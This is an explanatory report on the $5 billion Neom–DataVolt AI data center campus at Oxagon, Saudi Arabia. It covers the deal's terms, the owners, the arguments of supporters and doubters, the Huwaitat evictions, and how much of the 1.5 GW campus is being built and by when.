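# Neom and DataVolt's $5 billion AI data center at Oxagon

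## What Neom and DataVolt signed in February 2025

On 10 February 2025, at the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh, the Saudi development company Neom and the Saudi data center company DataVolt signed an agreement to design and develop an AI data center campus at Oxagon, Neom's industrial city on the Red Sea coast. An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips that train or run AI models; the two companies also call it an "AI factory". They planned a 1.5-gigawatt (GW) campus and hoped to run all of it on renewable power. DataVolt was to invest $5 billion in a first phase that would open by 2028. Builders started work on a first part of the site in 2026.

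Saudi ministries and companies use the LEAP conference to announce investments, and the Oxagon deal was one of the largest announced there in 2025. DataVolt's $5 billion made up about two-thirds of the day's total in Saudi Gazette's *Investments of over $7.5bn announced on second day of LEAP 2025* (2025). The public relations firm Edelman emailed reporters a photograph of the signing that day on behalf of Neom (2025). It shows the minister of communications and information technology, Abdulla Alswaha, with Neom's deputy chief executive, DataVolt's chief executive Rajit Nanda, and a member of each of the two families behind DataVolt.

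The press release on Neom's website is dated 10 February 2025 (Neom, 2025), but some accounts place the deal in February 2026. The mistake probably comes from Computer Weekly's *Neom partners with DataVolt on $5bn hyperscale datacentre project for digital infrastructure*, a February 2026 article that repeats the announcement and its quotations without giving the date of signing.

### The parties and their owners

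Neom is a project to build cities, ports and industry from scratch in Tabuk province, in northwestern Saudi Arabia. It dates from 2017 and had a planned initial investment of $500 billion. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the country's sovereign wealth fund, wholly owns the company in charge, so Neom's owner in the deal is the Saudi state. Data Center Dynamics (2025), a trade publication, noted in its report on the deal that Neom was well behind its original schedule and that at least 20,000 members of the Huwaitat tribe, who live on the land, faced eviction.

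Oxagon is the part of Neom meant for industry and shipping. It has its own port, its own chief executive (Vishal Wanchoo, at the time of signing) and an industrial quarter where the data center is to stand. Neom had already tried its hand at data centers there and elsewhere on its territory. It announced a $500 million joint venture for Oxagon with the Saudi company Ezditek in 2021, and a data center by the developer Tonomus opened in Neom in July 2023. Oracle was working on a cloud region, and in 2024 there were reports of talks about a 1 GW development at Oxagon, with few details. (When Martin (2026), in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, calls DataVolt's building the first data center in Neom, that leaves out the Tonomus one.)

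Vision Invest, a Riyadh holding company that specializes in infrastructure, founded DataVolt in 2023 and owns all of it. Two Saudi business families own Vision Invest. Their companies, Abdulkadir Al-Muhaidib & Sons and Abdullah Abunayyan Trading, hold equal shares, according to Argaam's *Lock-up period on Miahona major shareholder ends today* (2024). The 2024 share prospectus of Miahona, a water company in the same group, also lists the Abunayyan share as 50%.

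The families are known partly for their work in electricity. Vision Invest is a large shareholder in ACWA Power, a developer of power plants, and DataVolt drew much of its leadership from that company. MEED, a business publication on the Middle East, listed three former ACWA Power executives at DataVolt, including its chairman Paddy Padmanathan, who had been ACWA Power's chief executive, and Nanda, who had been its chief investment officer. They knew how to finance and build large energy projects in Saudi Arabia but had less of a record in data centers. By early 2025 DataVolt had announced plans for sites in Bangladesh and Uzbekistan, and in the week of the Oxagon signing it also took on a contract worth 2.5 billion riyals ($670 million) for a data center in Riyadh.

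ACWA Power also connects the two sides of the deal. In May 2025 the PIF, which owns Neom, held 44.2% of its shares, and Vision Invest, which owns DataVolt, held 22.7%, according to ACWA Power's prospectus for a new share issue. Mohammad Abunayyan, who attended the signing as a DataVolt board member, chairs ACWA Power's board. The two owners were therefore business partners before the Oxagon deal. That may well make it easier to build projects there, but it also makes DataVolt's signature weaker evidence of the site's appeal than one from a foreign developer with no Saudi ties, which could have built anywhere.

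### The published terms

Neither company has published the contract, and almost everything known about it comes from Neom's release.

According to the release, Oxagon "will lease" the land to DataVolt, so Neom keeps the land. The future tense leaves open whether the parties signed the lease that day or only agreed to sign one.

Oxagon will also provide "infrastructure support", which the release does not define. It could mean an access road and a water pipe, or the far larger commitment of providing the high-voltage lines and substations that a site of this size needs to run.

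DataVolt is to provide "an initial investment" of $5 billion for phase one, and Neom promised no cash. The release also does not specify how much of the $5 billion would be DataVolt's own capital and how much it would borrow, or give a budget for later phases.

Neom expected the first phase to be operating by 2028. The later phases, which on most readings make up the bulk of the 1.5 GW, have no date.

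In the headline of its release, Neom promises a "truly sustainable, net-zero AI factory campus". In the body, it calls full renewable power an "ambition" and says the project "is designed to operate at net zero", meaning that on balance it would add no greenhouse gases to the atmosphere. Net zero and full renewable power are different standards. A data center can draw electricity from gas-fired plants and still count as net zero if its owner buys enough offsets (payments for emission cuts elsewhere), whereas a site that runs entirely on renewable power burns no fuel for its electricity. Neither statement, as published, commits anyone to anything. Within hours, some coverage had dropped a qualifier. Saudi Gazette reported that the companies were building the world's first fully sustainable AI data center, although Neom had claimed only a first for the region.

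The terms that would show how firm the deal is are not public:

- the rent and the length of the lease
- the price of electricity, and who has to supply it
- penalties, if DataVolt opens late or Oxagon fails to deliver the infrastructure
- conditions that DataVolt may set before it spends, such as loans, customers or permission to import chips
- whether DataVolt must build the remaining phases, or merely may

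Companies rarely publish such things, so their absence is not suspicious. But without them, an outsider cannot tell whether DataVolt must invest $5 billion at Oxagon or only has the option to.

### What a developer supplies, and what a megawatt measures

A data center developer is closer to a landlord than to a technology company. It finds the land, secures the electricity, puts up the building and installs transformers, backup power, cooling and fiber connections. The tenant usually brings the computers, which in an AI data center are racks of specialized chips that can cost more than the building. Some tenants use the chips for their own models, while cloud providers rent out the processing capacity, or compute, to customers who may be on another continent. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* (2026) reported that Nebius, an AI cloud provider,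 had signed a preliminary agreement for space at Oxagon.

DataVolt's original business plan fits this division of labor. According to *DataVolt*, a profile by Al Muhaidib Group, one of the owning families, the company planned to start with wholesale colocation, renting large blocks of powered and cooled space to tenants who install their own equipment. It would take on "hyperscale" customers, the giant cloud companies, once it had some experience.

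At the signing, however, Oxagon executive director Howard Wu described something broader. According to Arab News' *Oxagon to host one of the world’s largest AI data centers* (2025), he spoke of a facility that DataVolt would build from the energy grid up to the AI servers, the operating system and the applications. If Wu meant this literally, DataVolt would own the chips as well as the building, and the $5 billion would have to cover both. The phrase in Neom's release, an "end-to-end data center solution", is too vague to settle whether he did. This uncertainty matters when comparing the $5 billion with the cost of another project, because a budget that includes chips is hardly comparable with one that doesn't.

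The size of a data center is normally given in megawatts (MW), a unit of power, and 1 GW is 1,000 MW. The figure is how much electricity the site can draw at any one moment. A 300 MW site running at full load for all 8,760 hours of a year would use about 2.6 million megawatt-hours, and a 1.5 GW site would use about 13 million.

Megawatts measure computing only indirectly, because each generation of chips does more work with the same electricity. A building that stays at 300 MW can become far more capable when its tenant replaces the machines. Wu said the industry prefers to measure by power because the supply stays roughly the same when the computers change.

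These figures are not all directly comparable, because some describe the whole site and others only the IT load, which is the power the computers draw, without cooling and other overheads. If the overheads equal a fifth of the IT load, a site with a 300 MW supply has 250 MW for its computers. Wu's figures were for the whole site, while the Al Muhaidib profile gives DataVolt's typical data center as 20 MW of IT load. With the same overheads, a 300 MW site would equal about twelve of those data centers, and the full campus more than sixty. Neom's release does not specify which measure its 1.5 GW refers to.

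### What the $5 billion was supposed to buy

The most important number missing from the release is the size of the first phase. The release mentions the $5 billion and the 2028 date in one sentence and "the 1.5-gigawatt factory" in the next, which makes them easy to conflate. MEED did this when it reported a 1.5 GW first phase for about $5 billion, as did MEES, a newsletter on Middle Eastern energy, when it reported that DataVolt would complete a 1.5 GW facility by 2028.

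Other outlets reported a much smaller start. Data Center Dynamics described a 1.5 GW campus whose first 300 MW would go live in 2028, and Arab News, which interviewed Wu at the conference, also gave 300 MW. Argaam's *NEOM, DataVolt to launch $5B AI factory in Oxagon* (2025) treated 1.5 GW as the upper limit for the whole project and assigned the $5 billion to phase one alone, but did not give that phase's size.

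On one reading, DataVolt promised the full campus within about three years, at $3.3 million per megawatt. On the other, it promised a fifth of that campus, at nearly $17 million per megawatt, and left the rest for later.

The smaller figure is very likely the right one. An executive of the landlord gave it on the day of the signing, and the reports of a 1.5 GW first phase look like a misreading of an ambiguous text. Three months later, Neom's publicists wrote in a pitch to journalists that the 1.5 GW campus would "scale with demand", which suggests building in steps. The pitch is on file in the US register of foreign agents (FARA (2025)). The 2026 plans are on a similar scale to the smaller figure, as Martin gives 360 MW as the next target after an initial 100 MW.

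The Oxagon first phase's $5 billion and 300 MW nearly match the figures DataVolt had used eleven months earlier for a nationwide plan. In March 2024, *Saudi Arabia pivots to ESG-friendly tech* (Aguinaldo, 2024) reported that the newly launched company wanted to invest "an initial $5bn" in data centers across Saudi Arabia. The plan named no locations, and Data Center Dynamics put it at more than $5 billion and around 300 MW.

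This may be a coincidence, or the Oxagon deal may be the old plan with a site now chosen. Mubasher's *DataVolt to develop AI-ready data center in Riyadh* suggests some overlap, since it describes the Riyadh facility, too, as part of DataVolt's $5 billion investment in Saudi Arabia. If there is only one $5 billion investment, and the Riyadh contract takes $670 million of it, about $4.3 billion would remain for Oxagon. If there are two, a company not much more than a year old had pledged some $10 billion in a single country. The published terms do not settle which it is, and it would be a mistake to add the two sums together until DataVolt clarifies.

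## What supporters and doubters say about the project

Most of the case for the Oxagon campus comes from people with a stake in it, above all Rajit Nanda, DataVolt's chief executive. Nanda expects Saudi Arabia to be one of the world's largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years, as it is of oil today, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026). He cites energy, connectivity and geography.

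Most of the skeptical analysts and journalists quoted below were writing about Neom's other projects or about Saudi AI plans as a whole, so applying their points to this campus requires some inference.

### Selling compute as the country sells oil

Electricity is hard to sell over long distances because it needs a grid connection all the way to the buyer, but fiber-optic cables can carry the results of a computation across a continent in a fraction of a second. A country with plenty of cheap power can therefore export it indirectly by running the chips at home and selling their output abroad. Nanda told Martin that DataVolt would sell the entire 1.5 GW abroad. The company plans to rely on existing subsea cables and cheap renewable power.

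Some outside analysts accept much of this. ABI Research's *From Petro Capital to Data Capital* makes a similar comparison with oil and stresses that Gulf governments control abundant energy, while data center expansion has stalled in the United Kingdom, Ireland and Spain. *Global AI Race* (2026), a paper from Rice University's Baker Institute, counts low-cost electricity, large capital reserves and a strategic position among the Gulf's advantages. The Saudi communications ministry, MCIT (2026), goes further, arguing that the nations offering "power, land, capital and regulation" will define the world's AI map for decades. However, these arguments are for the Gulf or Saudi Arabia as a whole and would support a data center near Riyadh or Abu Dhabi about as well as one at Oxagon.

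The comparison with oil is also imperfect. Saudi Arabia owns its oil but has to import the chips. *Meeting the compute imperative in the Gulf countries*, a paper by PwC's consultancy Strategy&, accepts that the region could export compute but warns that every replacement of the hardware renews its dependence on foreign suppliers. Unsold oil can stay in the ground and be sold later, but unused chip time is lost. A compute exporter therefore needs customers almost all the time, preferably on long contracts.

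Nanda responds that customers won't be scarce. He told Martin that the world is "out of compute capacity for the next 10 years" and that the shortage could slow the economy. The length of that forecast matters because Neom's August 2026 release gives an opening date, 2028, only for the first 100 MW, so selling the full campus abroad probably requires the shortage to last into the 2030s. Strategy&, by contrast, describes demand for compute as uncertain and volatile enough to produce either shortages or overcapacity.

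Asked about an AI bubble, Nanda said he saw none in data centers and chips, and that any bubble was in the valuations of startups building applications. The two may not be separable, because startups rent compute, often with investors' money, and would have less to spend on it if their valuations fell. A developer with long contracts from large, solvent tenants would be less affected than one that depended on startups.

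Aiman Al-Mudaifer, chief executive of Neom, the project's landlord, argued when construction began that the ability to secure power, land and connectivity "is becoming critical to the economics of AI", according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026). Some supporters would go further and say that these now decide where AI gets built. The same release lists Oxagon's advantages, including land already zoned for industry, large-scale energy and subsea cables to Europe and Africa.

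The argument is stronger on speed than on price. A 100 MW data center running at full load uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. If electricity at Oxagon cost $30 less per megawatt-hour than at a rival site in Europe, it would save about $26 million a year, which is small beside the roughly $1 billion that Martin reports the data center will cost. Getting a large supply two or three years earlier than a rival could be worth far more to a tenant, whose chips lose value while they wait for a connection. Whether Oxagon can offer that speed depends on the infrastructure support that Neom has yet to define.

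### Who the customers would be

Nanda's plan to sell everything abroad differs from other accounts of the project and seems to be newer than the deal. According to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026), the site is to serve both domestic and international customers. At the signing in February 2025, Nanda spoke of helping the kingdom become a "regional digital and AI hub", according to Computer Weekly, and Oxagon's then chief executive, Vishal Wanchoo, mentioned computing power for "regional and global impact".

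Perhaps Nanda was describing the space DataVolt hopes to fill itself, while Humain, the state-owned AI company that is its partner on the first 100 MW, has Saudi clients in mind. Neither company has explained the difference, which matters commercially because Saudi customers are in some ways safer. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) cites the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, which names a cloud-first policy for the public sector, backed by data sovereignty laws, as one of the main sources of demand in the kingdom. Agencies that must keep their data in Saudi Arabia can't take their business to Finland or Texas, as foreign customers can.

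The domestic market is too small for everything that Saudi companies plan to build. Hancock gives the country's data center capacity as 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, and Alvarez & Marsal put it at 12 watts per person, against around 50 in the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Closing that gap would take roughly another 1.5 GW, the size of the Oxagon campus. But Humain alone intends to build 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. With today's population, 6 GW would be over 150 watts per person, about three times the American level. Plans on that scale only make sense if foreigners buy much of the output.

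Some of the foreign demand may also depend on Saudi money. Humain plans a venture fund of at least $10 billion, and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said the fund will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centers or to employ people in the country. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates described this to Hancock as "industrial policy in a venture wrapper" meant to draw demand to Saudi data centers. A startup that buys capacity in return for an investment is a real customer, but it is weaker evidence of the country's appeal than a startup attracted by the price.

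Analysts who rate DataVolt itself highly have mostly looked at the Saudi market. S&P Global's *Saudi Arabia data center market* names it as one of two developers particularly well placed to win a significant share of Saudi capacity, and projects that the sector's load will grow at a rate of 29% from 2024 to 2030. This is probably the company's best independent endorsement, but it doesn't bear directly on Nanda's claim that the buyers will be abroad.

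### Why Oxagon now comes before The Line

For most of its history, Neom was best known for The Line, a car-free city made of two mirrored walls of buildings. *The Line wird immer kleiner* (Hochwarth, 2026) reports that the plan Saudi Arabia presented in 2021 was for a structure 170 km long, 500 meters high and 200 meters wide, with room for nine million people. In 2025, according to DW, Neom cut the length it would build to 2.4 km.

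In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that a year-long review of Neom was nearly complete and that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs the project, now envisioned something "far smaller". Many other outlets repeated the report, including The New Arab in *Saudi Arabia to scale back flagship NEOM project* (2026), which mentioned delays and cost overruns. These articles add little independent evidence because they all rely on the same unnamed sources.

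In April, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, the governor of the PIF, presented the fund's strategy for 2026–2030 and acknowledged that The Line was no longer a priority, according to *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venues* (Azhari and Maccioni, 2026). He said The Line was not vital before 2030, the original target for its first phase, and denied that the fund had canceled any projects. ArchUp's *NEOM suspends construction on The Line to prioritize Oxagon logistics hub* reported that Neom had stopped work on The Line and on Trojena, its mountain resort, until at least 2030, and would put $3 billion into Oxagon. ArchUp is a small architecture site, so the $3 billion figure deserves some caution.

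Al-Rumayyan called Oxagon the "primary economic and industrial engine" of Neom's current phase and said commercial feasibility would determine which projects came first, according to Gulf Construction's *NEOM initiatives will be rolled out in stages, focus on Oxagon now*. He listed data centers among Oxagon's parts, along with the port and an industrial district. An industrial city can earn rent from its first tenant, much earlier in its development than a city for nine million people, which needs enormous spending before it has anyone to charge.

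The war between the United States and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, gave Oxagon a second advantage. It disrupted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf, and Oxagon's port is on Saudi Arabia's opposite coast. Domus' *The Line?* (2026), citing a report by the news site Semafor, attributed part of Oxagon's new importance to the kingdom's need for other trade routes. This is a much better reason to build a port there than a data center, which needs the port mainly while builders and tenants are bringing in equipment.

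Supporters describe the kingdom's change of course on Neom as discipline. In *From Neom to wartime logistics, Saudi Arabia has learned to pivot* (2026), the Saudi commentator Ali Shihabi, who has served on Neom's advisory board, concedes that Neom's concept had risked outrunning its execution. But he argues that the kingdom changed course decisively and that its willingness to do so "is not a weakness". The PIF's new strategy fits this reading. According to Arab News' *Public Investment Fund* (2026), it puts more weight on returns, efficient investment and private money. heise's *Saudi Arabia significantly scales back Neom* cites an insider, quoted by the Financial Times, who similarly said the changes show that the government can adapt its goals.

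To doubters, Neom seems to lack a clear purpose and to have chosen data centers because AI attracts investment. The Real Deal's *Saudi Arabia's latest Neom pivot* (2026) presents the move as a retreat from "sci-fi urbanism" to something familiar to any property company. The best evidence for this view is that officials reportedly considered turning The Line itself into a data center hub, according to Pattanaik's *Neom project poised to undergo revision* (2026). Neom argued that the site offered seawater for cooling and cheap renewable energy, heise reports. But a site picked for a city of nine million is unlikely to be ideal for data centers as well.

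This criticism seems only partly fair to the DataVolt campus, though. Oxagon was an industrial project from the start, and Neom announced a data center venture there in 2021, well before the current enthusiasm for AI. Neom and DataVolt also signed their deal in February 2025, around the time the review began, so the review's conclusions can hardly have led to the campus. The review did make the campus more important to Neom. In 2025 it was a tenant's project in one district of a vast development, but by late 2026 it was one of the main things Neom could point to. Neom therefore has equally strong reasons to help it along and to talk it up.

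### Missed targets, tight money and preliminary deals

The most obvious reason for doubt is Neom's record on its earlier promises. Trojena was to host the 2029 Asian Winter Games, but the organizers have moved them to Almaty in Kazakhstan. In October 2026 Azhari and Maccioni reported, citing two sources, that Saudi Arabia had indefinitely shelved the Neom Stadium, a 46,000-seat World Cup venue planned inside The Line at an expected cost of $2.5 billion. Neom and the government's media office didn't reply to their questions. Experts interviewed for Times Higher Education's *Dream of Neom U dies amid doubts over desert megacity plans* (2026) said a planned research university is also unlikely to open. The university's president has moved to another project, and all official references to the university have disappeared.

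Neom's developers claimed that the offshore part of Oxagon would be the "world's largest floating structure", with a cruise terminal and an oceanographic research center, as Dezeen's *Oxagon port at Neom* reported. By May 2025, Neom's publicists were describing Oxagon as a "reimagined industrial city". Their pitch, Edelman's *Interview Opportunity with Oxagon and DataVolt Executives* (2025), discussed green data centers and did not mention the floating city.

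Neom replies that it is changing the order of its projects, not abandoning them. Hochwarth notes that its website now describes The Line's development as phased and driven by demand, and Al-Rumayyan has said that staged delivery will make Neom more efficient and financially sustainable. That may be a sensible way to build, but it leaves projects without deadlines, so Neom's promises are almost impossible to break. The fund's governor also denies any cancellations, and a stadium has disappeared without an announcement, which fits badly with Shihabi's praise for the kingdom's openness about changing course.

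I think most engineers would say that Neom's record on other projects counts less against the data center than it first appears to, because nobody had ever built anything like The Line, whereas companies around the world build data centers every month. Another reason is that DataVolt is responsible for the building, and it is a separate company whose leaders have financed large power projects. The record is more relevant to what Neom must provide, which is the land and undefined "infrastructure support". If Neom were late with substations or roads, DataVolt could be late through no fault of its own. I infer this risk from how Neom's other projects have gone, and no named critic appears to have raised it about this campus.

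The second criticism concerns the state's finances. According to Pattanaik, the Financial Times's January report on the review cited lower oil prices, tighter liquidity and heavy spending on Expo 2030 and the 2034 World Cup among the reasons. The war has since made the state's finances worse. In late September the finance ministry forecast a wider deficit than it had expected and a 3.6% fall in real GDP for 2026, which Azhari and Maccioni linked to a drop in oil activity.

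DataVolt is privately owned, so a shortage of state money wouldn't directly reduce its funds. But it could affect the campus through Neom, which has to provide the infrastructure, and Humain, both owned by the PIF. Kurt Davis Jr of Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the fund has been explicit that its companies "must reduce their draw on the sovereign". Humain is responding by preparing to go public and, according to Bloomberg, by seeking outside investors for a $2.5 billion data center fund. Humain says its building program remains on schedule despite the war.

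A tight government budget may help Oxagon in the short run. A government that can't pay for everything will favor projects that others pay for, such as a privately financed data center on leased land. MEED's *Neom’s industrial pivot gathers pace* (2026) describes a general shift toward projects with clearer commercial returns, with Oxagon at its center. But a tight budget would become a threat if private lenders held back and the campus needed rescuing.

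Doubters can also point to the gap between what has been announced and what has been contracted. In January 2026, almost a year after the signing, MEED Projects' *DataVolt/ NEOM*, an entry in a construction-tracking database, showed zero progress and a contract value of zero, and gave June 2026 as the expected award date for the main contract. The agreement with Nebius, the first outside tenant to come forward, is also preliminary. When Alvarez & Marsal estimated that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion would need up to $42 billion by 2030, even its sympathetic analysts assumed that developers would deliver only around half of the capacity they had announced.

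Supporters have a good answer to this for at least the first part of the site, where DataVolt and Humain announced on 31 August 2026 that construction had begun. Amin said that day that AI ambition "only matters when you can turn it into infrastructure", which nearly concedes the doubters' premise. The criticism still applies to the other 1.4 GW, but it is an inference from the public record, and a long gap between signing a framework and awarding contracts is normal for large projects anywhere.

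### The people who lived on Neom's land

The gravest charge against Neom concerns the people who already lived on the land, many of them members of the Huwaitat tribe. Saudi authorities moved them out and demolished villages to make way for the development. Data Center Dynamics reported that 20,000 or more people were moved, while the government's figure, cited in a BBC investigation in May 2024, is a little over 6,000. ALQST, a Saudi human rights group based in London, believes the true number is higher than the government's.

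In April 2020 Saudi security forces shot dead Abdul Rahim al-Huwaiti, who had posted videos refusing to leave his home. The state security agency said he had opened fire first, which rights groups dispute. In May 2023 United Nations human rights experts protested against death sentences for three other members of his tribe. A Saudi court had convicted the men on terrorism charges, but the experts said the authorities had reportedly arrested them for resisting eviction. Rabih Alenezi, a former Saudi intelligence officer, told the BBC that he had received orders to help clear one of the villages and that the authorities had permitted lethal force against anyone who resisted. The BBC could not verify the claim about lethal force.

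Saudi authorities say they offered residents competitive compensation, but ALQST says the payments fell well short of what officials had promised. The government and Neom declined to comment to the BBC on Alenezi's account.

These reports focus on villages near the planned course of The Line and don't establish that anyone lost a home for the data center's plot. But the state cleared the land for Neom, which is DataVolt's landlord and will receive the rent from the campus. If anything, cutting back The Line makes the evictions harder to justify, because the authorities removed people for a city that Neom may never build. The evictions could deter a foreign tenant even if the price and power supply were suitable.

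### The five questions in dispute

Supporters and doubters both accept that Neom overreached, that there is currently demand for more compute, and that Saudi Arabia has sun, land and money. They disagree on five questions, most of which evidence can help to answer.

- Scale and timing: will DataVolt build the whole 1.5 GW, or stop after the first phase or even the first 100 MW? Supporters point to the work now under way on the site, and doubters to Neom's habit of shrinking its plans.
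- Money and customers: will lenders and tenants make firm, long commitments? Nanda told Martin in September 2026 that financing for the first data center was close. Hancock thinks that finding long-term customers could be hard while the region is at war.
- Electricity: can Oxagon deliver enough power, at all hours and at a low price, and can all of it be renewable, as Neom said it hoped?
- Chips: will the United States allow enough of its best chips into the country? Nanda expects no difficulty. Soliman points out that Saudi Arabia lacks the export status that lets the Emirati company G42 buy advanced chips without a license until 2027.
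- Location: is the Red Sea coast a good place from which to serve the world? Supporters see cables to Europe and Africa and a port outside the Persian Gulf. Doubters see a country under attack by the Houthis, in a region where drones hit two Amazon data centers in March 2026.

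## How much is being built, and by when

DataVolt and Humain say they are building 100 MW at Oxagon, just under 7% of the campus that Neom announced in 2025. They have not named a contractor. Published opening dates for the 100 MW range from October 2027 to the end of 2028.

### From the signing to the start of construction

The project made little visible progress in its first year. MEED reported that in September 2025 DataVolt signed a memorandum of understanding under which the South Korean company LG Electronics would supply cooling equipment for Oxagon. Such a memorandum usually commits neither side to an order.

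On 12 January 2026 MEED Projects reported that DataVolt was evaluating bids for the main contract and was likely to award it within a month, although the same database entry gives an award date of June 2026. The bidders included two Indian engineering companies, Larsen & Toubro and Sterling and Wilson. It is unclear how much of the campus the bids covered. The entry describes the whole 1.5 GW, but the bids were probably for a first stage, since DataVolt is unlikely to have sought a contractor for all of it before it had any tenants.

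As of early December 2026, neither DataVolt nor Neom appears to have named a main contractor, and neither known bidder appears to have announced a win. Neom's 31 August release announcing the start of construction doesn't mention a main contractor, and neither does MEED's report on the announcement, although MEED follows contract awards in the region closely.

DataVolt may have signed a contract without announcing it, as private companies often do. It may also have started earthworks under a smaller contract while still negotiating the main one. This matters for the schedule because a site can be "under construction" for months before anyone has agreed to build the data center itself.

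Sterling and Wilson had signed a memorandum with DataVolt in September 2023 to develop and build data centers in India and Saudi Arabia, according to The Machinist's *Sterling and Wilson and DataVolt to develop data centres* (2023). A report on the alliance by the news site TND India put Sterling and Wilson's record at more than 20 data center projects with a total IT load of over 60 MW, or roughly 3 MW each. The first 100 MW at Oxagon would probably have been larger than all of those projects combined. Sterling and Wilson and Egypt's Hassan Allam Construction have since won a contract for a Riyadh data center that Humain is developing with the Saudi company Center3, according to MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026). None of this shows that Sterling and Wilson won the work at Oxagon.

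Humain launched in May 2025, after Neom and DataVolt had signed their deal, and joined the project later. That November it signed a framework agreement with DataVolt for a pipeline of several gigawatts, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN DataVolt break ground on NEOM* (2026). The August 2026 announcement expanded this partnership to cover the first 100 MW at Oxagon.

DataVolt and Humain have described their division of labor only loosely. DataVolt contributes its experience in developing, financing and operating the infrastructure, and Humain contributes its "capabilities across the AI stack". This probably means Humain will bring some of the users and perhaps some of the chips. Neither has published its share of the cost or the ownership.

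State-owned Humain seems to have joined the first part of DataVolt's existing project. Neom's August release still describes the 1.5 GW campus as DataVolt's, and MEED treats the groundbreaking as a continuation of the 2025 agreement. Middle East AI News probably overstates the change when it suggests that the new arrangement replaces that agreement, with Humain now acting as the master planner.

Humain also has many other sites to build on. By March 2026 it had secured 211 plots of land across Saudi Arabia for future data centers, according to the industry directory Baxtel, and in May it invited bids for infrastructure at a 6 GW campus in east Riyadh, according to MEED. Humain's involvement makes the first 100 MW at Oxagon more likely to be finished. It helps the later phases less, because they may have to compete with Humain's own sites for tenants and chips.

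### 100 MW, 360 MW and 1.5 GW

Reports on the project use three sizes, which are easy to confuse:

- 100 MW is the part on which the companies have announced construction.
- 360 MW is the first phase, which includes that 100 MW. The other 260 MW has no published completion date of its own.
- 1.5 GW is the whole planned campus. Neither Neom nor DataVolt has published a timetable or a budget for anything beyond the first phase. MEED Projects lists the whole project at $15 billion, with completion in December 2028, but gives no source for either figure.

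The first 100 MW is about 28% of the first phase and 6.7% of the campus. The complete first phase would be 24% of the campus.

The capacity with an official 2028 date has fallen by two-thirds in about eighteen months, though nobody announced a cut. In February 2025, Neom expected the entire first phase to be operating by 2028, and Data Center Dynamics' *DataVolt plans 1.5GW data center campus in Neom's Oxagon* (2025) put that phase at 300 MW. The first phase has since grown to 360 MW, but Neom's August 2026 release gives the 2028 date only for the first 100 MW. DataVolt could still finish more than 100 MW by the end of 2028, but it has not said that it will.

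It isn't clear why the first phase grew. Both figures could describe the same computers, with the second adding a fifth for overheads such as cooling, but Oxagon's Howard Wu described the 300 MW as the supply for the whole site, which would include overheads. MEED Projects lists the campus's 1.5 GW as IT load, meaning the power for the computers alone. If that is right, and overheads add a fifth, the full campus would draw about 1.8 GW.

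Even 100 MW is a lot by Saudi standards. The country's data center capacity grew from about 70 MW in 2021 to about 470 MW in 2026, according to *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026), a brochure for investors from the communications ministry (MCIT). All developers together added an average of about 80 MW a year, a rate DataVolt intends to exceed at one remote site.

If DataVolt built the full 1.5 GW campus in 100 MW blocks, one after another, and each took the 13 months that Nanda has set for the first, it would finish around the end of 2042. Saudi Arabia wants 6.9 GW of data centers nationwide by 2034, according to *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026). To finish Oxagon by the end of that year, DataVolt would have to add nearly 200 MW a year after the first block, about twice that pace. Some developers build at least that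 fast, but usually for a customer that has already committed to the space.

### When the first 100 MW will open

The official date for the first 100 MW is 2028, with no month given. Nanda has aimed for an earlier date. On 7 September 2026, Martin reported that DataVolt planned to complete the facility within 13 months, or by early October 2027. In October, Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported that operations would begin in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027. ServerNews' *Nebius арендует до 50 МВт в дата-центре в городе будущего Неом* (2026), a Russian trade report, gave the same quarter.

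| Stated in | Source | What would open | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Neom | First phase | By 2028 |
| January 2026 | MEED Projects | The project, described as 1.5 GW | December 2028 |
| August 2026 | Neom | First 100 MW | In 2028 |
| September 2026 | Martin, from DataVolt | First 100 MW | By about October 2027 |
| October 2026 | Arab News | First stage of operations | From the fourth quarter of 2027 |

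The dates for the first 100 MW are up to fifteen months apart. They may conflict less than they seem to, because words like "complete" and "available" can refer to different stages of a data center's construction:

1. The builders finish the structure and install the electrical and cooling equipment.
2. The grid operator connects the site to its permanent high-voltage supply.
3. Engineers test everything together at full load, and the developer hands the halls over to tenants.
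4. The tenants install their chips, connect them and start running work on them.

Developers often call a data center available at the third stage, when they can start charging rent, while someone hoping to use the computers would mean the fourth. A large site can also go through these stages one hall at a time. For example, DataVolt might hand over the first halls in October 2027, a tenant might start running its machines there by the end of the year, and the rest of the 100 MW might follow during 2028. That schedule would fit Neom's release and the reports about Nebius, but it would miss the target Martin reported for the whole facility.

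Installing equipment in the data halls also takes time. MEED Projects lists a planned density of 50 kilowatts per rack, so 100 MW of IT load would mean 2,000 racks, each with power, network and cooling connections to make and test. Nebius, which may take up to 50 MW, would have about 1,000 of them.

Neom's date seems safer to plan around. Its release quotes Nanda and came out a week before Martin's article, so DataVolt had presumably accepted "2028" publicly when it already had the 13-month schedule in mind. Companies often give their builders a tighter deadline than they give everyone else.

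### Whether 13 months is realistic

Nanda told Martin that the schedule would make the data center the fastest-built of its kind in the world. The schedule is fast, but builders in the United States have already done something similar.

In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe started work in June 2024 on the first two buildings of a campus for OpenAI. The two buildings have a combined capacity of more than 200 MW. OpenAI reported in July 2025, about 13 months after construction started, that it had begun running early workloads there, although only part of the capacity was in use. Elon Musk's company xAI says it took 122 days to build its first Memphis data center, which opened in 2024 with 100,000 chips. But xAI moved into an existing factory building, and it used mobile gas turbines because the grid connection was too small.

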